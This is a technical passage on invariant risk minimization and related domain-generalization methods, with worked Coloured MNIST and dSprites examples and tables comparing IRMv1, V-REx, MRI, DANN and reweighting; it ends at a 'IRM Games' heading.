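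### Two ways to divide the same images

In the original Coloured MNIST, both training domains contain red and green images. Suppose a developer receives the same images in one pool, half from each domain, and divides them by colour instead.

In the pool, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and the digit agrees with it 75% of the time. For a high digit (5 to 9), the odds that the label is 1 are

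$$\text{red: } \frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.85}{0.15} = 17, \qquad \text{green: } \frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 0.53$$

These correspond to probabilities of 94% and 35%. The same digit has very different label probabilities in the two domains, so the digit alone fails the condition of invariant prediction. Each pair of numbers in the table lists red images first, then green.

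| Representation | Marginal independence | Class-conditional independence | Invariant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit alone | Fails: 67.5% and 32.5% show a high digit | Holds: 75% and 75% of label-1 images do | Fails: a high digit has label 1 with probability 94% and 35% |
| Colour alone | Fails: 100% and 0% are red | Fails: 100% and 0% of label-1 images are red | Holds: no colour occurs in both domains |
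| Digit and colour | Fails: 67.5% and 0% show a red high digit | Fails: 75% and 0% of label-1 images do | Holds: no combination occurs in both domains |

With the original domains, the digit satisfied invariant prediction and the other two representations failed it. Treating each colour as a domain reverses all three results, although the images and labels are the same.

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, behaves slightly differently from the exact condition. It gives a penalty of zero to the predictor that combines digit and colour optimally, but also to the digit rule. The digit rule assigns 75% probability to the label that the digit suggests, and it is right about 75% of the images in each colour, so making it more or less confident would not help in either domain. However, among red images it gives label 1 an average probability of 59%, when the true rate is 85%. The penalty would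 detect this error if it also tested whether adding a constant to the output would reduce the loss.

Both penalties are zero, so IRMv1 selects the predictor with the lower log loss, whatever the value of λ. The loss is 0.35 for the predictor that uses digit and colour together and 0.56 for the one that uses the digit alone. IRMv1 therefore selects the combined predictor, which is right on only 10% of test images. With the original domains, IRMv1 selected the digit-only predictor once λ was above about 62.

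Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the developer wants to find. They cite Peters and colleagues, whose rule against splitting data by an effect of Y applies to colour here. Most red images have label 1, so selecting only red images changes how likely a high digit is to have label 1.

### Why the best predictor always passes

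The result for Coloured MNIST is an instance of a general fact, which follows from the definitions. Suppose that the attribute can be read from the input, so that A = a(X) for some function a, and that each attribute value is a domain, so that D = A. For a label that is 0 or 1, let

$$f^*(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$$

be the Bayes-optimal predictor for the pooled data. No other predictor has a lower expected loss. It satisfies IRM's condition for the following reasons:

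1. Anyone who knows the input already knows the domain, so the domain adds no information about the label. For every input x in domain d,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X = x, D = d) = f^*(x)$$

2. Now take all the inputs in domain d for which the predictor outputs some value h. By step 1, the expected label of each is h, so their average is also h:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f^*(X) = h, D = d] = h$$

3. The right-hand side does not depend on d, so the expected label given the output is the same in every domain where that output occurs. This is invariant prediction.

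The IRMv1 penalty is zero too. Let g(x) be the log-odds of f\*(x). Under the log loss, the derivative that IRMv1 squares is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f^*(X) - Y)\, g(X) \mid D = d\right]$$

By step 1, the expected value of Y for each input is f\*(x), so the derivative is zero in every domain.

The Bayes-optimal predictor also has the lowest possible loss in each domain, so it solves ERM, IRM and IRMv1 at any λ. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, IRM with attribute values as domains therefore gives the same predictions as ERM.

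The argument fails at step 1 for the original Coloured MNIST domains, because a red 3 can come from either domain and is more likely to have label 1 in one than in the other. IRM needs the same input to have different label probabilities in different domains. This can't happen when the domains are values of an attribute that the model can detect from the input, because no input then occurs in two domains.

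The attributes that Wiles and colleagues chose are mostly visible in the input. Colour and lighting are easy to see. Each camera in iWildCam stays in one spot, so the scenery identifies the location. Wiles and colleagues also note that different hospitals' equipment can stain cells differently. If an input reveals the attribute imperfectly, step 1 holds only approximately.

At the other extreme, the input may not reveal the attribute at all. Suppose the developer converts the images to greyscale but still divides them into domains by their original colour. A model can no longer use colour, so the problem is already solved, yet every representation fails invariant prediction. Even a representation that ignores the image fails, because 85% of the originally red images have label 1, compared with 15% of the originally green ones.

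The argument also doesn't rule out that IRM could help when data are limited or the model is too simple to represent f\*. But any such benefit must come from those limitations, not from the invariance condition that motivates the method.

### Calibration across groups

Fairness researchers had already studied this situation, with groups of people in place of colours. A model is calibrated within a group if its probabilities are correct for that group. For example, of the people in the group to whom it gives a 70% chance of the outcome, 70% have it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, use "group calibration" to mean sufficiency of the model's score, which is invariant prediction with groups as domains.

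Liu and colleagues prove that, under reasonable conditions, a model's deviation from group calibration is bounded by its excess risk, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the Bayes-optimal predictor's. Ordinary training reduces excess risk, so it tends to produce group calibration by itself. This extends the argument above to predictors that are only approximately optimal.

For squared loss and an attribute that the input reveals, a simple version of the bound follows in two lines. The excess risk of a predictor f is the mean squared difference between f and f\*. Because the expected label of each input is f\*(x) in its own group,

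$$\mathbb{E}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X), A] - f(X)\Big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left|f^*(X) - f(X)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(f^*(X) - f(X))^2\right]}$$

The left side is the average error in the model's probabilities within groups, and the right side is the square root of the excess risk. For the digit rule in Coloured MNIST, these are 0.26 and 0.28, so the bound is nearly exact. The digit rule is badly calibrated within each colour because it ignores colour, as the developer wants, and so loses the accuracy that colour would provide.

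Liu and colleagues also prove that a model violates the other two fairness criteria, independence and separation, more strongly as its excess risk falls. The optimal classifier for the pooled images is an extreme case, since it predicts "1" for every red image and "0" for every green one, even among images with the same label.

This makes Arjovsky and colleagues' proposal to use groups of people as domains less promising. If the model can infer a person's group from the input, IRM requires a property that ordinary training already tends to produce.

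Calibration can still reveal a spurious correlation if the domains differ. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) propose calibrating a model in several domains to help it generalise. They prove that a linear classifier with normally distributed features gives no weight to the spurious features if it is calibrated in enough sufficiently varied domains. This doesn't contradict the result of Liu and colleagues, because it requires the relationship between the spurious features and the label to change between domains. In the original Coloured MNIST domains, for example, the optimal pooled predictor gives a red high digit a 94% chance of label 1, but the correct figure is 92% in one domain and 96% in the other, so no single probability is right in both.

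### Matching features across attribute values

Dividing by colour affects feature-matching methods differently. DANN now penalizes a representation that encodes only colour, because colour identifies the domain with certainty. But DANN also penalizes encoding the digit, which agrees with the colour 67.5% of the time and so helps to predict the domain.

The next table compares the representations under a perfect domain classifier that receives the images in their natural proportions. The divergence is how much the features reduce the domain classifier's log loss. The first row shows a model that ignores the image.

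| Representation | Log loss on the label | DANN: divergence | Class-conditional DANN: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit alone | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Colour alone | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Digit and colour | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Of these four options, DANN favours digit and colour together when λ is below about 0.33, the digit alone when λ is between 0.33 and 2.1, and no features when λ is higher. DANN therefore gives the right answer for some values of λ, which it did not do with the original domains. The range is narrow, however, and of the values Wiles and colleagues tried (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), only λ = 1 falls within it.

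Full marginal independence would reduce accuracy. The most accurate classifier that answers "1" equally often for red and green images is right on 59% of the pooled images, compared with 75% for the digit rule. Zhao and colleagues describe this conflict between matched features and unequal label rates, and the recipe creates it whenever the attribute and label are correlated.

Class-conditional DANN avoids the conflict because, among images with the same label, the digit is independent of the colour. The digit's divergence is therefore zero, and the method favours the digit at every λ above about 0.5, whereas with the original domains λ had to be above 21. Treating each colour as a domain lowers this threshold because the domains now differ completely in colour, while the original ones differed only slightly.

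Domain MixUp gains little from treating each colour as a domain. It then blends each red image with a green one. If m is the share of red in a blend, the expected label is 0.85m + 0.15(1 − m), or 0.15 + 0.7m. The best prediction from colour follows the same formula as before blending, and the correlation between colour and label falls only from 0.70 to 0.67 when α is 0.2. LISA works well with colours as domains because it pairs red and green images that have the same label.

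### Reweighting

A developer who knows the attribute of every training example can remove the correlation directly. Wiles and colleagues define the weight of an example with label y and attribute a as

$$W(y, a) = \frac{p(y, a)}{p_{\mathrm{train}}(y, a)}$$

where p is the distribution that the developer would like to have, usually one in which all combinations are equally common. In the pooled Coloured MNIST, 42.5% of images are red with label 1 and 7.5% are green with label 1, and the proportions for label 0 are the reverse. The weights are 0.59 for images whose colour agrees with the label and 3.33 for the others.

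After reweighting, the digit satisfies all three conditions with colours as domains. Let Z be the digit. Reweighting makes the label independent of the colour, and does not change the fact that the digit is independent of the colour given the label. Therefore

$$P(Z, Y \mid A) = P(Z \mid Y, A)\, P(Y \mid A) = P(Z \mid Y)\, P(Y)$$

The joint distribution of digit and label is the same for both colours. Within each colour, half the images show a high digit, 75% of label-1 images show a high digit, and a high digit has label 1 with probability 75%.

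But ERM would now find the digit rule too. Colour no longer carries information about the label, so the Bayes-optimal predictor for the reweighted data uses only the digit. If Wiles and colleagues resampled the data for every method, their experiments on spurious correlation measure what each method adds to resampling, which should, in theory, be enough on its own.

Reweighting has practical limits. It depends heavily on a few examples, and a standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

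$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

For the pooled Coloured MNIST, this is 51% of the actual sample size. If colour agreed with the label 99% of the time, it would be 4%.

Some combinations may not occur at all, and no weight can make up for missing examples. In the spurious-correlation version of dSprites, each of the three shapes has its own colour, and the six other combinations can appear only in the N extra images. If N is 10, each of these six has a 31% chance of having no examples, so on average about two are missing.

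Another problem is that a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so its total loss stays close to zero however the examples are weighted. The weights can still influence which solution training reaches, especially if training stops early, but they no longer rule out a network that uses colour and memorizes the exceptions. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* reports that in earlier experiments on real applications with distribution shift, neither reweighting nor methods that focus on the worst-off group improved significantly on ERM.

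### Labels without noise

In dSprites, unlike Coloured MNIST, the intended feature determines the label exactly. An ellipse always has the label "ellipse", whether it is red, green or blue, so shape satisfies invariant prediction however strongly shape and colour are correlated. The Bayes-optimal predictor also uses only shape, so IRM no longer favours the wrong predictor.

IRM also does not help the model learn to use shape instead of colour. Suppose that 99% of blue images show ellipses. A model that uses only colour and gives "ellipse" a probability of 99% for every blue image is calibrated on those images. If it is also calibrated on the other two colours, its penalty is zero. Only the loss on the remaining 1% favours shape, as it does in ERM. If a network tends to learn colour first because colour is easier to detect, the penalty does not counteract that.

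Even without label noise, requiring marginal independence lowers accuracy when each shape almost always has its own colour. Features that are independent of colour must then be almost independent of shape, so the model's accuracy on the three shapes falls to about a third. Class-conditional independence allows the model to use shape, since all ellipses have the same shape feature whatever their colour.

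It therefore helps to check whether label rates differ between attribute values before adopting the recipe. If they are similar, the recipe does not force matching methods to discard the label, and the digit or shape can satisfy all three conditions. If they differ, the developer can reweight the data first or use a class-conditional method. For IRM, it is better to define domains by another variable, such as the country in the cow example, that changes how strongly the attribute and the label are correlated without changing what the useful features imply about the label. A developer who knows the attribute can also construct such domains by sampling, as some text experiments do.

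### Inferring domains

When nobody has recorded the attribute, a method has to find the domains itself. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method called EIIL, which works in three steps:

1. Train a reference model with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed, and divide the training examples into two domains so as to make its IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
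3. Train a new model with IRM on those two domains.

On the pooled Coloured MNIST, the reference model predicts the label the colour suggests. The division that maximizes its penalty puts the images it classifies correctly in one domain and the rest in the other. Colour always agrees with the label in the first domain and never in the second, while the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. For a reference model that uses only colour, the penalty is about 150 times as large as with the original domains. Both domains contain red and green images, so this division avoids the problem with dividing by colour. Creager and colleagues report that EIIL did better on Coloured MNIST than invariant learning with the original domain labels.

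EIIL relies on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. If colour agreed with the label only 65% of the time in training, ERM would learn to use the digit, and EIIL would separate the images by whether the digit agrees with the label. The digit would then look unreliable and colour stable, so IRM would learn to use colour.

No method can avoid this kind of failure using the pooled data alone. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that learning invariant features without domain labels is impossible in general unless the developer supplies further information. Coloured MNIST allows a simple version of the proof. Consider two possible worlds, each with two equally large domains in which both labels are equally common:

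| | Colour agrees with label | Digit agrees with label | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% | Digit |
| World 2 | 85% and 85% | 70% and 80% | Colour |

Digit and colour are independent given the label within each domain, and they remain so when the two domains are pooled. In both worlds, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled data and the digit in 75%. The pooled data therefore have the same distribution in both worlds. A method trained only on the pooled data will behave the same way in both, so it will rely on the wrong feature in at least one.

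Lin and colleagues add an auxiliary variable, such as when or where each example was collected. Their method learns how to divide the data using this variable, and it requires two conditions. First, given the invariant features, the auxiliary variable must provide no further information about the label. Second, for each spurious feature, there must be some division based on the variable in which the feature's relationship with the label differs between groups.

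Colour fails the first condition in Coloured MNIST. For a high digit, the probability of label 1 is 75% when the colour is unknown, but 94% or 35% when it is known, depending on the colour. The original domain label satisfies both conditions because it changes the relationship between colour and label but not the one between digit and label. A developer can't confirm the first condition from the data without already knowing which features are invariant, so they have to rely on knowledge of how the data was collected.

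## When does invariant risk minimization fail, and do its successors repair it?

Even with well-chosen domains, IRM can select a model that relies on the nuisance attribute. Some failures come from the invariant prediction condition itself, and others come from the approximation in IRMv1 or from how developers train it. Most successors repair one failure by making a different assumption about how domains differ, so they can fail where IRM succeeds.

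### Too few domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model with two groups of features. The label Y is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. In domain d, the features are

$$Z_1 \sim N(Y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad Z_2 \sim N(Y m_d,\ s_d^2 I)$$

The relationship between Z₁ and the label is the same in every domain, whereas the means m_d and the spread s_d of the k features in Z₂ change between domains. The input X is a function of Z₁ and Z₂, and both can be recovered from X. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data, so sampling error does not cause the failures they find.

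If that function is linear, IRM's success depends on whether the number of training domains N is greater than k. When N > k, under mild conditions, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero head ignores Z₂. When N ≤ k and the means m_d are linearly independent, some representation that uses Z₂ satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on Z₁, so IRM selects a model that uses Z₂.

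For example, let Z₁ be a single feature with mean Y, and let Z₂ consist of two features with means Y and 2Y in the first domain and 2Y and Y in the second. All variances are 1 and both labels are equally common. The relationship between each feature in Z₂ and the label differs between the domains, but the sum of the two features, T, has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both. The log-odds of label 1 given T are therefore 3T in both domains, so T satisfies invariant prediction. In the last column of the table, the means of Z₂ are −Y and −2Y.

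| Features used | Error, training domains | Error, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| T | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Z₁ and T | 1.0% | 93.2% |

A third training domain in which both means are 2Y would solve the problem. T would have mean 4Y and log-odds 4T in that domain, and no other informative combination of the two features would pass in all three domains.

This threshold is lower than the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, and it comes with a proof of what goes wrong below it, but it is still hard to meet. Scans from four hospitals would be enough only if the hospitals differed in at most three such features, and real scans probably differ in many more. Coloured MNIST meets the threshold because it has two domains and one nuisance feature, though its features are not Gaussian.

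Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that as few as two training domains can be enough under different assumptions. Suppose the input and label can take only finitely many values, and their probabilities are an analytic function of a parameter that varies between domains. (An analytic function is so smooth that its values on a short interval determine it everywhere.) Then for almost any two training domains, a predictor that satisfies IRM's exact condition in both satisfies it in every domain. A coincidence like T is unlikely because there are only finitely many ways to group the inputs into features, whereas with continuous features one can adjust the weights until the domains agree.

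Kamath and colleagues also show why the smoothness matters by constructing a continuous family of domains in which the digit is equally reliable up to a certain parameter value and less reliable beyond it. Even infinitely many training domains below that value would not reveal the change.

### Invariance that ends where the training data end

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

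1. In the space of Z₂, draw a ball around each of the points m_d and −m_d for every training domain. Make the balls large enough to contain nearly all the training examples.
2. For inputs inside a ball, let Φ output only Z₁.
3. For all other inputs, let Φ output both Z₁ and Z₂.
4. Apply the head that ERM would choose for Z₁ and Z₂ together.

In high dimensions, the balls can contain almost all the training examples. If Z₂ has 100 features with variance 1, balls with a radius of about 14 miss at most four training examples in a million. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction outside the balls, and on those few examples the model does better than the invariant one because it uses more information. In a new domain whose means are far from all the balls, the model uses the ERM predictor on nearly every input. If the correlation with Z₂ reverses strongly enough there, the error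 rate can exceed 97%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the nonlinear case. Their theorem shows only that IRM's objective does not exclude models that switch behaviour at the edge of the training data. It does not show that gradient descent finds these models, and a network would have to learn an odd rule to make the switch. But no method that evaluates a model only on training data can exclude them, and the paper extends its results to several of IRM's successors.

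The construction needs a region with little training data. Coloured MNIST has no such region with respect to colour, because every combination of digit and colour occurs in both training domains. Kamath and colleagues report that *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) argues that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the domains overlap substantially. Overlap alone is not enough, because one of that paper's variants of Coloured MNIST keeps the label probabilities for each image the same in every domain. The best pooled predictor then passes IRM's test, for the same reason as when each colour is a domain.

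### A predictor that IRMv1 accepts and IRM rejects

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the model's output would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues use a two-bit version of Coloured MNIST to show what this check can miss. Let x₁ be 1 for a high digit and −1 for a low one, let x₂ be 1 for red and −1 for green, and let the label Y be 1 or −1. x₁ equals Y 90% of the time. x₂ equals Y 80% of the time in the first training domain and 75% in the second.

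Consider predictors of the form f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with squared loss. Write r for E[x₁Y], which is 0.8, and c_d for E[x₂Y], which is 0.6 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second. The penalty is zero if E[f²] = E[fY] in each domain, which gives

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 r c_d\, w_1 w_2 = r w_1 + c_d w_2$$

Subtracting the equation for one domain from that for the other leaves

$$2 r\, w_1 w_2 = w_2$$

If w₂ is zero, the solution is either the digit rule (w₁ = 0.8) or a constant output of zero. Otherwise, w₁ = 1/(2r) = 0.625, which gives two more solutions, w₂ = ±0.331. The one with positive w₂ has the lowest training loss of the four, so IRMv1 selects it when λ is very large. The table gives half the mean squared error.

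| Predictor | Weights on digit and colour | Training domains | Test (colour agrees 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 and 0.25 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 and 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.63 and 0.33 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 and 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM at test, but the predictor they list gives 0.30.)

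IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and a larger λ makes this worse. The predictor passes the IRMv1 penalty because two errors cancel. When the digit and colour both indicate label 1, it outputs 0.96, but the correct expected labels are 0.95 and 0.93 in the two domains. When the digit indicates label 1 and the colour disagrees, it outputs 0.29, but the correct values are 0.38 and 0.50. The output is too high in the first case and too low in the second, so no rescaling would correct both. Exact IRM rejects the predictor because it compares the label probabilities for each output separately.

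If colour agrees with the label more than about 72% of the time in every domain, adding domains does not change which solution IRMv1 selects. The extra solutions exist only when the digit predicts the label correctly more than 85.4% of the time (or less than 14.6%). For the log loss, the corresponding figure is about 92%. The original Coloured MNIST does not have this problem because its label noise limits the digit's accuracy to 75%. The standard test of IRMv1 therefore misses a failure that occurs when the intended feature predicts the label well.

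The practical damage is smaller than the losses suggest. The first three predictors in the table all choose the label indicated by the digit, so they are right 90% of the time in every domain and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the same agreement rates, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with an architecture that processed digit and colour separately.

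### Choosing between invariant predictors

Another result from Kamath and colleagues concerns exact IRM. Their example has two features, which we can think of as medical tests that return −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means "inconclusive". Each test has the same relationship with the diagnosis in every hospital:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1] = 0.3\, x_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_2] = 0.3\, x_2$$

The first test is inconclusive a third of the time at every hospital, while the second is inconclusive at a rate that varies between hospitals. The relationship between the diagnosis and the two results together also varies between hospitals, so an invariant predictor can use only one of the tests.

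Half the mean squared error is 0.5 minus 0.045 times the probability that the chosen test is conclusive. If the second test is usually conclusive in the training hospitals, IRM selects it. In a new hospital where that test is nearly always inconclusive, the model does no better than a constant answer, although the first test would have worked as well there as in training. IRM fails here despite finding every invariance correctly, because it ranks the invariant predictors by their training loss.

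A stricter condition, that features and labels have the same joint distribution in every domain, would exclude the second test. But Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict in general, because even a feature that determines the label can't satisfy it when label rates differ between domains.

### Features that identify the domain

IRM's constraint has no effect on a feature value that occurs in only one domain. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that this becomes a serious problem when the domain predicts the label better than the intended feature does. A network can then reduce its loss by learning to recognise the domain.

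They test this on Coloured MNIST Plus, in which the digit still predicts the label correctly 75% of the time but there are three colours. The parameter ρ is the share of images in each class that have the most common colour in training.

| Domain | Images with label 1 | Most common colour, label 1 | Most common colour, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 90% | Green | Red |
| Training 2 | 10% | Blue | Red |
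| Test | 50% | Red | Green or blue |

A model given only the domain could predict the label with 90% accuracy, and colour predicts the domain well. At ρ = 0.9, guessing the first domain for green images and the second for the rest is right 88% of the time.

To remedy this, Guo and colleagues add a class-conditional matching penalty to the IRM penalty. The added penalty discourages the model from using features that identify the domain, because the distributions of those features differ between domains even among images with the same label. One version uses an adversary, like class-conditional DANN, and another uses maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance. The table gives test accuracy for the adversarial version, averaged over ten runs.

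| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| Class-conditional matching alone | 30% | 29% | 26% |
| IRM | 58% | 51% | 49% |
| IRM with matching | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73% | 73% | 74% |

The combination helps at the two lower values of ρ but not at 0.9, where it scores about the same as a model that always gives the same answer. Guo and colleagues also tried EIIL, which infers its own domains, and it did worse than IRM with the given domains at all three values.

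IRM fails on these data, but features that identify the domain may not be the main reason. Red images make up the same share of each class in both training domains. The feature "red or not red" therefore satisfies class-conditional matching exactly, as the digit does, and at ρ = 0.9 it predicts the label with 92.5% accuracy in training. This explains why matching alone did no better than ERM. Guo and colleagues found that IRM still failed when they balanced the labels within each domain. After balancing, "red or not red" satisfies invariant prediction as well as class-conditional matching.

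Without balancing, the digit itself does not satisfy invariant prediction, because a feature with the same label probabilities in both domains could produce label rates of 90% and 10% only if it were at least 90% accurate. So neither condition singles out the digit, and the improvement at lower ρ probably depends on how the two penalties interact during training. This dataset is a poor test of class-conditional matching, which is still a reasonable precaution against features such as a hospital's metal token.

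### Collapse to a constant output

A model that always outputs zero has no penalty in any domain, since rescaling zero changes nothing. This makes IRMv1 hard to train, as we can see by considering a predictor wx₁ that uses only the digit. With squared loss, the IRMv1 objective for one domain is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^2 - 2rw + 1\right) + \lambda\, w^2 (w - r)^2$$

The derivative is

$$(w - r)\left[1 + 2\lambda w (2w - r)\right]$$

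The correct weight, w = r, is always a minimum. But once λ exceeds 4/r², a second minimum appears near zero, with a barrier between the two. For the original Coloured MNIST, r is 0.5, so this happens once λ is above 16. A new network whose outputs are close to zero will stay near zero if the penalty is that large from the start. Training first with little or no penalty moves the outputs past the barrier, which is why the schedule matters.

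Sampling error can remove the correct solution. Kamath and colleagues compare two sets of three two-bit domains. In the first set, the digit disagrees with the label exactly 25% of the time in every domain. In the second, the rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour rates are also slightly different. Differences of this size are typical of estimates from several thousand images. With the exact rates, increasing λ leads to the digit rule. With the altered rates, the solution is similar at first, but as λ increases it abruptly becomes a predictor that always outputs zero, because no useful predictor satisfies the condition exactly in all three domains. For these rates, the digit rule scores worse than always outputting zero once λ is above about 7,400. The random search that Arjovsky and colleagues used allowed values of λ up to a million.

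Huh and Baidya (2022) observed the same collapse in networks in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 had a log loss of 0.69 in training and at test, which is the loss from always answering "50%". Raising the penalty late in training did not prevent this. They then used an augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimization method that adds a second term for each constraint and increases its weight while the model violates the constraint. This method works with a moderate λ of about 10. Accuracy on the test domain of Coloured MNIST rose from 23% to 66%, close to the original result. Much of the instability therefore comes from the optimizer rather than the objective.

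The original result also depended on how Arjovsky and colleagues tuned their networks. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment used arbitrary settings for ERM but chose IRMv1's from a random search, judging each candidate by its lowest accuracy across the training and test domains. Kamath and colleagues trained networks with 100 random settings. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM on the original problem, so its advantage there does not depend on tuning with test data. But the network with the best training objective had a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero, so a developer without test data has no obvious way to choose a network.

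*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) extended the Coloured MNIST experiment and found that IRMv1 does better when the spurious correlation varies more widely between training domains. This is because the penalty on the predictor that combines digit and colour optimally for the pooled data is proportional to the square of the gap between the domains. In the original problem, the digit rule scores better once λ exceeds about 62. That threshold falls to about 15 if colour agrees with the label 75% of the time in one domain and 95% in the other. With 84% and 86%, it rises to about 1,550, and collapse is a greater danger at such a large λ.

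### V-REx

V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020 in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalizes differences in loss between domains:

$$\min_f \ \sum_d R^d(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_d\left(R^d(f)\right)$$

If the link between colour and label changes between domains, the loss of a model that uses colour also changes. The penalty does not require a derivative with respect to a head or depend on a linear approximation.

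V-REx repairs the two-bit failure of IRMv1, at least among predictors of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The difference in loss between two domains d and d′ is

$$w_2 (r w_1 - 1)(c_d - c_{d'})$$

This is zero only if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/r = 1.25. With w₁ = 1.25, the loss is at least 0.28, compared with 0.18 for the digit rule, so V-REx selects the digit.

But V-REx assumes that the right model has the same loss everywhere. The regression example with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ violates this assumption, because the variance σ² of the noise in Y differs between domains. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the mean squared error is

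$$\sigma^2\left[(a + b - 1)^2 + (b - 1)^2\right] + b^2$$

The risk is the same in both domains only if the bracket is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. With a large λ, V-REx therefore predicts Y from its effect alone, the relationship that IRM was designed to reject. A medical model could fail in the same way if diagnoses were noisier at one hospital than at another.

### MRI and invariant correlation

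Huh and Baidya argue that IRM's main weakness is its indirect route to invariance. It compares the model's output with the labels separately in each domain, and once the head is a single number, passing every comparison no longer implies that the domains agree. Their method, MRI, compares the domains directly. It requires the average output for each label to be the same in every domain, which is a weak form of class-conditional independence. The practical version requires only that

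$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\, Y \mid D = d] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\, Y \mid D = d']$$

For a linear model, this condition is linear in the weights. If the stable features have the same relationship with the label everywhere, their contribution cancels, and the weights on the k changing features must satisfy N − 1 equations. With N > k sufficiently varied domains, the only solution is to give those features no weight. Rosenfeld and colleagues require the same number of domains, but this proof does not need Gaussian features or binary labels. The problem also has a single minimum, so the trained model does not depend on the starting point.

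Huh and Baidya compared the methods on the original Coloured MNIST and on a version in which the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 100% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. The last row gives results for ERM trained on data in which colour is unrelated to the label.

| Method | Original: test accuracy, log loss | Reliable digit: test accuracy, log loss |
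|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10%, 1.44 | 80%, 0.73 |
| IRMv1, usual penalty | 23%, 0.69 | 52%, 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66%, 0.69 | 91%, 0.47 |
| MRI, usual penalty | 63%, 0.66 | 86%, 0.40 |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 65%, 0.64 | 90%, 0.29 |
| ERM, correlation removed | 74%, 0.58 | 94%, 0.24 |

MRI is much easier to train, but with a good optimizer IRMv1 is just as accurate. MRI still reaches a lower loss, mainly when the digit is reliable. This fits the two-bit analysis, where relying on colour distorted the model's confidence without changing its answers. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, two sets of real photographs, neither method improved significantly on ERM. Huh and Baidya attribute this to a lack of overlap between the domains.

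*Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) proposes a similar condition for domains with different amounts of noise, and it too uses the two-bit problem as a case study. Suppose a model reads the digit exactly in the first domain of Coloured MNIST, but with random noise of variance 0.25 in the second, perhaps because the images are blurred. The best weight on the digit now differs between the domains, so IRMv1 penalizes the digit rule. With squared loss and a very large λ, it selects weights of 0.43 on the digit and 0.41 on colour, while V-REx selects 0.58 and 0.29. Noise unrelated to the label doesn't change the average of f(X)Y, so a condition on that average still selects the digit alone.

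MRI requires the distributions of the label and of the stable features to be the same in every domain, as Huh and Baidya acknowledge. In the regression example, σ² differs between the domains, so the average of f(X)Y, which is (a + 2b)σ², is equal in both only if a = −2b. The resulting predictors are uncorrelated with Y, so the best of them always outputs zero.

The next table collects these calculations. All are for linear predictors with squared loss and a very large λ.

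| Problem | IRMv1 | V-REx | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 75% reliable, as in Coloured MNIST | Digit | Digit | Digit |
| Digit 90% reliable | Digit and colour | Digit | Digit |
| Digit 75% reliable, noisier in one domain | Digit and colour | Digit and colour | Digit |
| Regression with different noise in Y | Cause | Effect | Always zero |

No method gets all four right, so a developer would have to know whether the label noise, the measurements or the mix of inputs differs between domains. IRM was originally meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

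### IRM Games

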